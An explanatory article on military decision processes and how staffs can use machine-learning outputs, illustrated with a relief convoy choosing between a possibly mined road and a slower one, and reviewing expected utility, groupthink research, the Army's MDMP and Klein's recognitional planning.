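# Military decision-making processes and the use of machine-learning outputs

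## Decisions, predictions and decision support

Military decision-making is how a commander, usually helped by a staff, gets from a problem to a chosen action. Armed forces teach it as a *decision process*, an ordered series of steps that includes clarifying the task, gathering information, comparing options, choosing, acting and reviewing the result. Most of these procedures are designed for information from scouts, reports, maps and instruments. A growing share now comes from machine learning, a family of techniques in which a computer program, the *model*, extracts statistical patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. A *machine-learning output* is whatever a trained model returns, such as a label on an image, a score, a ranking, a forecast, a proposed plan or a piece of text.

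Suppose a relief convoy has to bring food to a town cut off by fighting. The northern road is short but may be mined. The southern road is probably clear but takes a day longer, and the town is running out of food. A model built on records of earlier mine finds estimates a one in twenty chance that the northern road is mined. Whoever chooses the road needs to know what that estimate can be used for.

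### Who decides, and how fast

*ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command and control, assigns command to an individual, not to a headquarters or an organisation. Commanders may delegate authority, including to their staff, but they stay accountable for whatever the command does or fails to do. The staff gathers and analyses information, drafts plans and recommends courses of action. Operators run the sensors and the software, so they are often the first to see a model's output, and sometimes only they know about a problem with its input, such as a dirty camera lens. In the convoy's case, an engineer reports on mines, a logistics officer proposes routes, an operator runs the model, and the commander, or an officer acting with the commander's authority, chooses the route.

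How much of this process a decision goes through depends on the time available. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a guide for US Army division staffs, describes three groups working in parallel. One cell controls current operations, another prepares the next phase, and a plans cell works on what comes after that. With enough people, the plans cell can complete the full Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), the Army's seven-step staff procedure, in about two days. It then hands a plan with day-by-day detail to the cell preparing the next phase, which refines the plan into blocks of two to four hours and checks, as reports come in, which of the planners' assumptions have proved true.

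Decisions made in minutes follow a different process. *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from Army doctrine published commercially by The Lightning Press, contrasts the MDMP, which seeks the best solution, with a faster procedure that seeks a timely and effective one. Leaders using the faster procedure skip the formal comparison of options and may do much of the analysis in their heads.

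Three days' notice is enough time to send engineers up the northern road or ask for a second set of images. If the warning arrives when the trucks are already at the junction, the convoy leader can do neither, so any checking of the model has to happen before the trucks leave.

### Why a prediction is not a decision

A weather app gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A person walking to a job interview in a good suit takes an umbrella, while another going for a run doesn't. Both may be choosing well, because getting wet would have different consequences for them.

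The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay base their account of military AI, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), on this difference. They define *prediction* as filling in missing information from the available data. That information can be about the present, such as whether a mine lies under the northern road now, as well as the future. *Judgement* is specifying payoffs, which means deciding what matters and how much, including which losses are acceptable. A decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action, and machine learning has greatly reduced the resources needed for prediction.

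The same predicted risk of one in twenty may be far too high for a convoy carrying blankets but quite acceptable for one carrying the only insulin in the district. The decision also depends on how many people ride in the trucks, how a day's delay would affect the town, and whether engineers can walk ahead, none of which changes the model's prediction.

The umbrella example is simple partly because carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. Often the action changes the outcome that the model predicts. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) gives the example of a salesperson who has a model's probability that each customer will buy. People commonly misread the probability as a recommendation, but the model does not include the salesperson's decision, and a customer who is almost certain to buy may not need a call.

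The same problem arises with predictions of road safety. If the records show few mine strikes on a road because engineers cleared it before every trip, a model built on those records will rate the road as safe. If the staff then stops sending engineers, that rating becomes wrong.

Using a model's predictions to make decisions can also cause harm while making the model appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a theoretical analysis, shows how this can happen with medical models that predict patients' outcomes. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, the patients' decline confirms the forecast. A road's bad rating could persist in a similar way, because nobody drives the road and so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the rating.

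Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, want researchers to examine predictions, decisions and outcomes separately. Their civilian cases show that predictions can have little effect on decisions or outcomes. A Wisconsin system that warns schools about likely dropouts had weak or no effects on students' success. In a large pilot study, caseworkers mostly ignored software recommendations on job programmes for the unemployed. At Georgia State University, graduation rose by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, but the trial tested a whole advising programme built around data, so the rise cannot be attributed to the predictions alone.

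### What a model returns, and what remains to decide

The convoy's staff might meet several kinds of output in one morning.

| Output | Example | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Label | An image model marks a patch of disturbed earth as "possible mine" | Whether a mine is there, and whether to stop, probe or drive round |
| Score | The northern road gets 0.05 | Whether 0.05 matches how often such roads really have mines, and how much danger this cargo justifies |
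| Ranking | Five roads in order of safety | Whether even the top road is safe enough, and how far it is ahead of the next |
| Forecast | Rain will close the southern road by Thursday | Whether to leave early, wait or repair the road |
| Generated plan or text | A language model drafts the movement order, or summarises forty patrol reports | Whether the contents are true, what is missing, and which goals and losses the draft takes for granted |

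A drafted plan with timings and a recommended route is harder to handle than a label, because it looks finished, while a label is clearly an input to further work. Any such plan trades speed against danger. If the staff did not set that trade-off, it came from the developers' choices or the training data, so the plan contains a judgement that nobody in the headquarters made. Rankings have the same problem in a milder form, because they depend on how "best" is measured.

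### From decision trees to language models

A *decision support system* is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision that they make. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions, and developers gradually built more expert knowledge into them. Software of this kind always returns the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which a staff officer can check by hand. Anyone can also read, dispute or change a rule that flags every unpaved road engineers have not inspected for thirty days.

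In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing all the rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Such models can recognise objects in images and find patterns in radar, audio or seismic signals. Large language models, the newest type, learn from very large amounts of text and generate text. Vendors offer them for preparing briefings, drafting reports and answering questions in ordinary language.

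Older rule-based methods are still in use. Wood and colleagues describe a commercial platform, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image models and text analysis with alerts that follow user-written rules, and lets users ask questions in plain language. It may therefore be impossible to classify a whole product as rule-based or learned. An officer deciding how far to rely on an alert has to know which component produced it.

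Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is widely used, but they warn that it implies a benefit. A system can also weaken the human role in a decision, for instance through automation bias, the habit of following an automated system's advice more than its reliability warrants.

By September 2026, 1.7 million of about 3 million US defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models for back-office and other tasks, and about half a million of them used it nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. The Maven Smart System, which brings military data streams together for commanders, grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, according to *More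 than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These counts do not show how many decisions rest on a model's output.

### Sound decisions that end badly

If a convoy takes the road that the evidence favoured and its second truck hits a mine, the explosion alone does not show whether the staff decided badly, because a choice supported by the evidence can still turn out badly.

Suppose careful staffs choose roads with a 2 per cent chance of a strike, and careless staffs choose roads with a 10 per cent chance. A single safe arrival is almost no evidence of which kind of staff chose the road, since careful staffs get through 98 times in 100 and careless ones 90 times. A strike is better evidence, because it is five times as likely under a careless staff. But if nine staffs in ten are careful, then out of 1,000 trips the careful staffs make 900 and suffer 18 strikes, while the careless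 ones make 100 and suffer 10, so nearly two thirds of the strikes happen to careful staffs.

Longer records are more informative. Over twenty trips, a careful staff has about a two-in-three chance of no strike, while a careless staff has about a one-in-eight chance. But few headquarters make twenty comparable decisions under comparable conditions, so a reviewer usually has to examine the process: what the staff knew at the time, what it asked, which options it considered and why it chose as it did.

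Army doctrine partly separates the quality of a plan from its outcome. In a passage that Harrell quotes, the test of a good plan is "whether the plan facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events", not whether things went as planned. This test still depends on a kind of result, because it judges a plan by its usefulness once events begin. The commander also remains accountable for the outcome, however careful the staff was. That accountability is compatible with a separate review of the process, since a headquarters that examines only the loss will learn little about whether its next decision should follow the same steps.

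### The question of transfer

In December 1950 General Matthew Ridgway took command of the US Eighth Army, which was retreating in Korea. *ADP 6-0* reprints his account of what he meant to do before making any large decision. He would get General MacArthur's estimate of the situation, hear the staff's appraisal, and then visit every commander in his battle area and "look into his face and the faces of his men". He would then choose between holding and attacking.

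Ridgway was checking his sources, and the older procedures implicitly depend on someone being able to do this. The convoy's commander can ask a patrol leader whether the patrol walked or drove the northern road, how far it got, and whether it was still light. Engineers can't question a mine detector, but they have its test results, and experienced ones know which soils produce false signals. The transfer question is whether procedures that depend on the staff being able to judge and question a source's reliability still work when the source is a learned model.

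The doctrine publication *ADP 6-0* defines data as unprocessed observations from a collector of any kind, "human, mechanical, or electronic", which people then process and analyse. A model's output fits badly into that scheme. A red dot on the map looks like an observation from an electronic collector, but it is the product of an earlier analysis that the staff did not see.

The headquarters may be unable to learn the reasons behind that analysis. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe learned models as "black boxes", in which the path from input to output is often hard to understand. A language model will explain its answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the answer. Opacity alone does not disqualify a source, because people can be opaque too. The same Army manual quotes the psychologist Gary Klein's remark that people often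 cannot describe what they noticed in a situation. But a commander has usually watched a scout be right and wrong over months. The nearest equivalent for a model is a record of tests under similar conditions, which the headquarters may not have.

Errors in machine-learning outputs are harder to spot because they lack warning signs such as a tired scout's hesitation or the crackle of a failing radio. A wrong label appears on the screen in the same box and colour as a correct one, and a language model can write a fluent road report that includes a nonexistent bridge.

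A model's accuracy can also depend on where it is used. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program widely used in hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. A hospital that relied on the vendor's figures would not have known this. War makes the difficulty worse because opponents react. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an adversary who faces a good predictor to change the problem. For example, whoever lays mines can move to the southern road once the convoys do.

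It is hard to say how often any of this happens in a headquarters. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024) reviewed 158 articles from a 2022 search. Of these, 77 were on military subjects, and none of those was a quantitative study of risks. Much of the measured evidence on how people and models fail together therefore comes from hospitals, courts and welfare offices, which handle many cases and record the outcomes.

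## What makes a decision process good

To judge the convoy decision by its process rather than by whether a truck hit a mine, a reviewer needs a standard for a good process. Management theorists, engineers and psychologists have each proposed one, and their proposals overlap a good deal. Researchers have also tested whether decisions that meet these standards turn out better, mainly by studying the decisions of US presidents.

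### Simon's phases

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, divided decision-making into three phases in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). *Intelligence* is noticing that something calls for a decision and finding out about it. Simon borrowed the word from the military but meant more than information about an enemy. *Design* is inventing and working out possible courses of action, and *choice* is selecting one of them. Simon later added a fourth phase, *review*, which is assessing past choices.

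For the convoy, intelligence includes learning about the mines and learning that the town has food until Friday. The phases rarely happen in strict order. While working out how to use the southern road, the staff may discover that nobody knows whether its bridge can carry a loaded truck, and must then go back to gathering information.

The phases are a rather weak standard. A reviewer can use them to check that each kind of work took place, but not whether the staff did it well. For example, a staff that spent two minutes on a single route would still have gone through the design phase.

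### Expected utility

Decision analysis, a discipline that took shape in American engineering and business schools in the 1960s, asks for more. The staff lists its alternatives, the outcomes that could follow from each, the probability of each outcome under each alternative, and how good or bad each outcome would be. It then calculates the *expected utility* of every alternative *a*:

EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | a) × U(oₙ)

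P(o₁ | a) is the probability of the first outcome if the staff chooses *a*. U(o₁) is the utility of that outcome, a number that represents how much the staff values it. The best alternative has the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding the results.

Suppose the staff assigns a utility of 100 to an arrival on time with nobody hurt, 0 to a mine strike, and 96 to a safe arrival one day late. With a one in twenty chance of a strike, the northern road has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95. If the southern road is certainly clear, it scores 96, so the convoy should go south, though only by a small margin. The 96 means that the staff would find a certain late arrival just as good as a gamble with a 96 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 4 per cent chance of the worst. Working out how a staff should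 set such numbers is harder than calculating with them.

Suppose someone suggests sending engineers up the northern road ahead of the trucks. This takes half a day, which lowers the value of a safe arrival to 98, but it cuts the chance of a strike by nine tenths, to 0.005. The expected utility is 0.995 × 98, or about 97.5, which is higher than that of either original option. (A real calculation would also have to include the danger to the engineers.) Comparing the two roads could not have produced this idea, because the formula ranks only the options that someone has already thought of.

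The same method can measure the value of information. If the convoy can choose only between the two roads, a perfectly reliable report on the northern one would let it go north in the 95 cases out of 100 when that road is clear and south in the other five. That gives an expected score of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 96 = 99.8, which is 3.8 points better than going south without a report. So the staff should wait for the report only if waiting would lower the expected score by less than 3.8 points.

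The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the formula its modern justification in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The proof covers only consistency, so a staff that badly underestimates the number of mines can apply the formula correctly and still send the trucks down the wrong road.

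### Careful decisions and defective ones

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann were more interested in how people make poor decisions under stress. Their book *Decision Making* (1977) lists seven criteria for a careful decision and seven closely matching symptoms of a defective one. Aldag and Fuller reprint both lists in their critical review, *Beyond Fiasco* (1993).

| A careful decision-maker | Symptom of a defective decision | In the convoy's case |
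|---|---|---|
| Considers a wide range of options | Incomplete survey of alternatives | The staff discusses only two roads |
| Considers all the objectives and values at stake | Incomplete survey of objectives | Nobody mentions the drivers' safety on the way back |
| Weighs the costs and risks of each option | Failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice | Everyone likes the southern road, so nobody asks about its bridge |
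| Searches for new information | Poor information search | A patrol came back yesterday and nobody has spoken to it |
| Takes in new evidence and expert advice, even if unwelcome | Selective bias in processing information | The staff accepts the reassuring report and picks holes in the alarming one |
| Looks again at every option before choosing | Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | The staff ruled out the river in spring, when it was in flood |
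| Plans how to carry out the choice and what to do if it fails | Failure to develop contingency plans | The trucks have nowhere to turn round |

Janis is better known for *groupthink*, his explanation of how capable people come to show these symptoms. In his account, members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. They censor their own doubts and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full theory. In particular, the closeness of the group, which Janis considered essential, had no consistent effect in the experiments.

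The list of symptoms doesn't depend on that theory, since a tired staff with little loyalty to each other could show all seven. Some experiments help explain how the symptoms arise. In one that Aldag and Fuller describe, student teams worked on a school personnel problem under leaders trained either to press for their own solution or to stay open. The teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a leader who closes off discussion of the alternatives has, almost by definition, already produced one of the symptoms.

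Aldag and Fuller have a more basic objection to standards built from lists of errors. A football team has to do more than avoid fumbles to play well. Similarly, a group may reach a better decision than any of its members could have reached alone, and counting errors doesn't measure that kind of success.

### The decision-quality checklist

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis, and the consultant Carl Spetzler worked with colleagues to develop a checklist that businesses now use widely. It has six requirements: an appropriate frame, creative and workable alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The *frame* is the question the decision-maker is trying to answer. "Which road should the convoy take?" is a narrower frame than "How do we get food to the town by Friday?", which also allows for a boat or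 an airdrop.

Most of what the four standards ask for is common ground.

| Task | Simon | Expected utility | Janis and Mann | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Intelligence | Taken as given | Survey of objectives | Frame |
| Find options | Design | Alternatives | Wide range, including rejected ones | Creative, workable alternatives |
| Gather information | Intelligence | Outcomes and probabilities | Active search, including unwelcome evidence | Reliable information |
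| Settle what matters | Part of choice | Utilities | Survey of objectives and values | Clear values and trade-offs |
| Choose | Choice | Highest expected utility | Weighing every option's costs and risks | Sound reasoning |
| Act and follow up | Review | Not covered | Detailed and contingency plans | Commitment to action |

All four schemes require alternatives, information about their consequences, and a comparison between them. The schemes agree least in the bottom row, and only Simon's has a separate stage for examining past choices.

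Researchers also disagree about how to combine the parts into an overall judgment. Howard and Spetzler's followers treat the six requirements as links in a chain, so a decision is only as good as its weakest part. Researchers who use Janis and Mann's list usually count the symptoms, so a staff with one fault scores better than a staff with three. The chain is the better guide if the one fault is that nobody considered the only safe road. But three small lapses may not matter if one option was clearly better than the others.

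The checklists also don't settle how much care is enough. A staff that continues an "active search" for information too long may act too late to save the town from starving. Simon argued that people cannot examine every option and that they sensibly stop when they find one that is good enough. Decision analysis gives a more precise answer, the 3.8 points above, but the staff can calculate it only if it already has the necessary numbers.

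### Nineteen crises

*Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) is the best-known test of whether good process brings good outcomes. They examined how US presidents and their advisers made decisions in 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, and scored the decision in each crisis for the presence or absence of Janis and Mann's seven symptoms. Beckner (2012), in *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, summarises their definition of a high-quality process as one relatively free of these symptoms. Outside experts rated the outcomes by their effects on vital US interests and on international conflict.

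Crises with more symptoms of a poor decision process tended to end worse for US interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, Esser (1998) counts this as support for one part of Janis's theory, the link between a poor process and a poor result. The finding does not support the rest of the theory, because the study of these crises did not measure whether the advisers were a close-knit group.

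Nineteen cases can be enough to show that such a relationship exists, but they are too few to measure its strength precisely. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If a study of 19 independent cases found a correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 (weak) to about 0.8 (very strong). The crises were also not fully independent, because only five presidents held office in those years and many decisions therefore shared a leader and some of his advisers.

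### The dispute over the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy met for days with a group of advisers known as ExComm, then imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis regarded ExComm's work as a model of careful decision-making. It was a particularly attractive example because it contrasted with the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that the same administration had backed the year before.

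*Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2010) describes how Kennedy changed his decision process between the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis. He assigned some advisers to challenge assumptions, brought in more people, including outsiders with other kinds of expertise, and left some meetings so that the others would speak more freely. Such a change within one administration was rare among the book's cases. In Beckner's reading, the administration returned to a poor process over Vietnam. Many of the same people took part in all three decisions, so differences in their ability are unlikely to explain why the process varied.

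In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), the political scientist David Welch checked the 19-crisis study's account of the missile crisis against newer evidence. He thought the study had misread ExComm, and he concluded that its sources were incomplete. Better records were then becoming available, including transcripts of ExComm's meetings that Welch and Blight had recently introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Welch questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for judging the quality of a process.

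Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Their original result rests on 19 crises, so removing one would not necessarily change it. But Welch had picked the best documented of the 19. If memoirs and early histories were misleading even about that crisis, they may well have been misleading about crises that left fewer records, and no one can tell the direction of the errors from the scores alone.

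It is unclear how many decisions ExComm made. Esser describes a reanalysis in which the psychologist Clark McCauley divides the crisis into two decisions. The group first decided quickly that a tough military response was necessary, which McCauley classed as groupthink. It then considered carefully what form the response should take and chose the blockade. A coder who looks only at the second decision would see an exemplary process and miss that the group had already ruled out the non-military options. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, goes further and argues that faulty premises guided ExComm throughout.

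Anyone reviewing the convoy would face the same difficulty. The staff may have carefully compared the northern and southern roads on Wednesday, after somebody decided in passing on Monday to send the food by truck.

### Later cases, and better separation of the ratings

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They coded each process from case-study materials using their own definitions, and took the outcome ratings from a survey of 21 foreign-policy experts. They then used regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once, on three groups of factors: the situation (such as stress and lack of time), the structure of the group, and how it processed information. Group structure and information processing were both significantly related to outcomes for national interests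 and for international conflict, while the situation mattered very little.

Their 2010 book extended the approach to 39 cases across nine administrations and corrected two weaknesses in Janis's original case studies. Janis had chosen clear successes and clear failures, whereas Schafer and Crichlow chose major decisions without regard to how well they had gone. Janis had also judged both the process and the outcome himself. In the 2010 study, the two researchers coded the process separately, and their outcome raters did not know the hypotheses. The researchers marked each fault in the process as present or absent and added up the faults in each case. One such fault, poor information search, means that a group "fails to pursue information that may be available and necessary" for evaluating its options.

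The book again links the quality of the process to that of the outcome, which makes it harder to dismiss the 1987 result as an accident of Janis's favourite examples. However, the two later studies don't independently confirm each other, because the same two researchers designed both and coded the processes in much the same way.

### Hindsight and easy crises

The researchers who coded these processes almost certainly knew the outcomes, since cases like the Bay of Pigs are famous because they failed. Aldag and Fuller cite experimental evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad. Using separate raters for the outcomes keeps one person's opinion from determining both scores, but it doesn't remove hindsight from the process scores. Hindsight may also affect the sources, because officials and historians look for ignored warnings after a disaster and often find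 them, while similar warnings can go unnoticed after a success.

Another explanation for the results is that easy crises allow good process. A president who faces a weak opponent and has two weeks to decide can consult widely, hear objections and draw up contingency plans, and will probably succeed anyway. Process and outcome would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because stress and time pressure had little effect on outcomes or the quality of information processing. But a crisis can be hard in other ways, for instance if every option is bad. It is also difficult to distinguish a small effect from none with 31 cases.

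An experiment can avoid both problems by giving groups different procedures for the same task and scoring their answers against a key. Aldag and Fuller report one such study from 1985, in which groups of students did an exercise about surviving while lost at sea. The procedures changed how long the groups took but had no effect on the quality of their decisions. Groups of highly dominant people did better. The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the study is not strong evidence about crises, but it does count against the assumption that more procedure brings better answers.

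### From presidents to staffs

A headquarters differs from a president's circle of advisers in ways that could make process matter more or less. This literature is about "difficult decisions", which Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2013), in *I Won't Back Down*, describe as involving complicated and uncertain information and hard trade-offs between conflicting objectives. Their examples are the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis. Military staffs face such decisions too, but most of their work is smaller and more repetitive. They divide it among trained specialists and follow a written procedure, while a president can change how advisers work from one crisis to the next.

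There is some evidence that having a procedure at all improves decisions. *Antecedents of groupthink (1996)* looked again at the 19 crises and identified five conditions that had led to errors in handling information. Two of them were the lack of a tradition of methodical procedures and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership. Esser's review includes a study of the jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean, where most of the supposed causes of groupthink were present but none of the symptoms of a poor decision appeared. The researchers credited this mostly to methodical procedures. But the jury also had no leader pushing for a particular verdict, so the case can't separate the effect of procedure from that of leadership.

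A staff that already has a manual would benefit more from a comparison between two procedures, or between following the manual fully and cutting it short. The presidential cases include neither comparison. They give a commander reason to worry if nobody has questioned the preferred route, but they don't show whether another two hours of comparing routes would be worth the delay.

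## Military staff procedures and faster alternatives

Armies have long disagreed about how much time a staff should spend comparing plans. The US Army teaches its staffs to develop several *courses of action*, or candidate plans for a mission, and compare them before the commander chooses one. Critics led by the psychologist Gary Klein argue that experienced commanders seldom work this way, and that a staff would do better to spend the time testing the commander's first workable idea. Each side can cite one or two experiments.

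### The seven steps

The U.S. Army used to describe its full planning procedure, the MDMP, in its general staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014). It has since moved the procedure to a separate planning manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022).

| Step | What the staff starts with | What it produces | The commander's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from the higher headquarters, or a mission the commander expects | A planning timetable and a first warning to subordinate units | Gives initial guidance, including which steps to shorten |
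| 2. Mission analysis | The order, the guidance, and what the staff knows about the ground, the weather and the people there | A problem statement, a proposed mission statement, and lists of tasks, limits, assumptions and information gaps | Approves the mission statement, states the result wanted and says what kinds of plan to develop |
| 3. Course of action development | The approved mission and guidance | Several plans, each with a sketch and a short description | Amends or rejects plans before the staff analyses them |
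| 4. Course of action analysis (wargaming) | The plans, and what an opponent might do | Refined plans, with known weaknesses and the points where someone will have to decide | May attend, but often leaves this to the staff |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The wargame results and the criteria for judging plans | A recommendation | Usually none until the staff briefs the result |
| 6. Course of action approval | The recommendation | One approved plan | Chooses a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work |
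| 7. Orders production | The approved plan | A written order and a briefing for those who will carry it out | Approves the order |

For the convoy, the order might be to get food into the town by Friday. During mission analysis, the staff records its assumption that the southern bridge can carry a loaded truck and asks an engineer to check. It then develops a northern plan, a southern plan and perhaps one that sends engineers ahead. In the wargame, officers talk through each plan hour by hour. One represents the convoy, another represents whatever could disrupt it, such as rain or someone laying new mines, and a third records what went wrong and when.

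To compare plans, staffs commonly use a decision matrix. They score each plan on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results. Suppose safety has a weight of 3, speed 2 and ease of control 1, and the staff scores each from 1 to 5. The northern plan gets 3 for safety, 5 for speed and 3 for control, which makes 9 + 10 + 3 = 22. The southern plan gets 5, 2 and 3, which makes 15 + 4 + 3 = 22. An officer who prefers the northern plan can make it win by one point by raising its control score from 3 to 4, and nobody can check the new score against anything. The matrix also lacks the probabilities that an expected-utility calculation would include.

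The procedure requires more notice than the planning itself takes, because subordinate units also need time to prepare. Under the Army's one-third, two-thirds rule, which Harrell applies to division orders, a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it. If the full MDMP takes a division's planners about two days, they need six days' notice to complete it within the rule. A convoy staff with three days' notice would have one day to plan.

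NATO's closest equivalent is its operations planning process, in which joint headquarters follow much the same sequence from mission analysis to the commander's choice of a course of action. British officers use an estimate built on seven questions. *Decisions, decisions… and even more decisions*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, lists these questions, which begin with the enemy's actions and the commander's own task and end with resources, timing and control measures.

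### Boyd's loop and the price of time

From the 1970s John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, gave briefings that described conflict as a contest between cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Officers call this cycle the *OODA loop*. Orienting means fitting new observations into what a person already knows from training, experience and culture. Boyd thought it was the most important part because it affects what people look for next and can lead them to act without making a separate decision.

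The side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. If minelayers need two days to notice that the convoys have changed roads and to move their mines, a staff that can plan and complete a trip in one day stays ahead of them. If the staff needs three days, the mines may be on the new road before the trucks are. Speed gives this advantage only against something that reacts, not against a hazard such as a weak bridge.

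The loop describes tempo but gives no method for choosing. It does not specify how many options to consider, how to compare them or when to stop looking for information, so a commander could complete it quickly by choosing at random.

The loop does give planners a reason to weigh the benefit of each step against the time it takes. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, a Swedish conference paper, Thunholm (2000) concludes that a planning procedure should keep only the steps that improve the decision enough to justify their time. Peter Thunholm, an army officer and psychologist, also assumed that an acceptable plan now is better than one that is superior on paper but may be out of date before anyone can use it. The US Army has some sympathy with this view. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, opens with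 General Patton's remark that a good plan carried out now beats a perfect one next week.

Some evidence suggests that quick decisions need not be worse. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* used move-by-move data from professional chess tournaments and compared each move with the best one a chess engine could find. Faster moves tended to be better, even after allowing for time pressure, the complexity of the position and how distinct the alternatives were. This is probably because strong players move fast when they recognise what to do and think for a long time when they don't, so the finding doesn't mean that hurrying a player improves the move.

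### How experienced people choose

In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) describes his theory of *recognition-primed decision*. People recognise a situation as typical, recognise a typical course of action for it, and evaluate that action by mental simulation (imagining how it would unfold). If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action. If they can't fix it, they drop the action and try the next one that comes to mind. They take the first option that works and never compare several at once.

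A convoy leader who has driven a district's roads for a year might reach a village on market day and find the market empty. The leader takes this as a sign that local people know of some danger ahead, and immediately thinks of the farm track around the village. The leader imagines the first trucks getting through but the heavy fuel truck sinking in the soft ground by the stream, so he or she leaves that truck behind with a guard and takes the others around. The decision might take a minute, and the leader might find it hard to name a second option afterwards.

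Klein's team began by studying firefighters in the 1980s and found that fire commanders rarely compared options. Later work on military staffs had similar findings. In an analysis of how command teams on US warships assessed a situation, 87 per cent of the exchanges of information involved matching events to ones the team had met before, and another 12 per cent involved building a new explanation for what was happening.

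These studies describe what skilled people do, but they don't show that staffs should plan this way, because common practice can be bad practice. The value of recognition also depends on the experience behind it. The convoy leader's reading of the empty market is useful if the leader has seen empty markets before and learned the reason each time. A leader who has made fifty trips without meeting a mine has learned very little about what a mined road looks like.

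### The Recognitional Planning Model

In *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), John Schmitt, a former US Marine Corps officer, and Klein made that further argument and turned the theory into a staff procedure. They drew on studies, begun in 1995, of command posts from battalion level up. They reported that most staffs ignored the formal models unless someone was checking that they followed doctrine. In the Army's version, mission analysis alone then had 17 sub-steps.

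Their sharpest criticism of the MDMP was that it has the least experienced people develop the plans and leaves the commander, who has the most experience, only to choose one. In an earlier study by Klein, Schmitt and others, a commander produced better options than the staff in much less time.

Their Recognitional Planning Model (RPM) begins with the commander naming a base plan, alone or with at most five or six trusted advisers. The commander does this while still working out what the mission requires, because trying out a solution often makes the problem clearer. For example, someone who proposes the southern road soon asks whether the food will last the extra day that route takes, and so learns that Friday is the real deadline. The staff then checks whether the plan is feasible, breaks it into tasks for particular units, wargames it, and writes the order, much of which already exists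 by then. The staff can return to any earlier stage if it finds a fault.

| MDMP step | What happens to it in the RPM |
|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Stays |
| Mission analysis | Takes place together with the naming of a base plan |
| Course of action development | Shorter: one plan instead of several |
| Course of action analysis | Shorter: the staff wargames one plan, though against several things an opponent might do |
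| Course of action comparison | Dropped |
| Course of action approval | Dropped as a separate step, because the commander has already chosen, subject to the tests |
| Orders production | Stays, but starts much earlier |

The staff may still consider a second plan if it seems clearly better. The staff then imagines the consequences of each plan, without scoring them on a common list of criteria.

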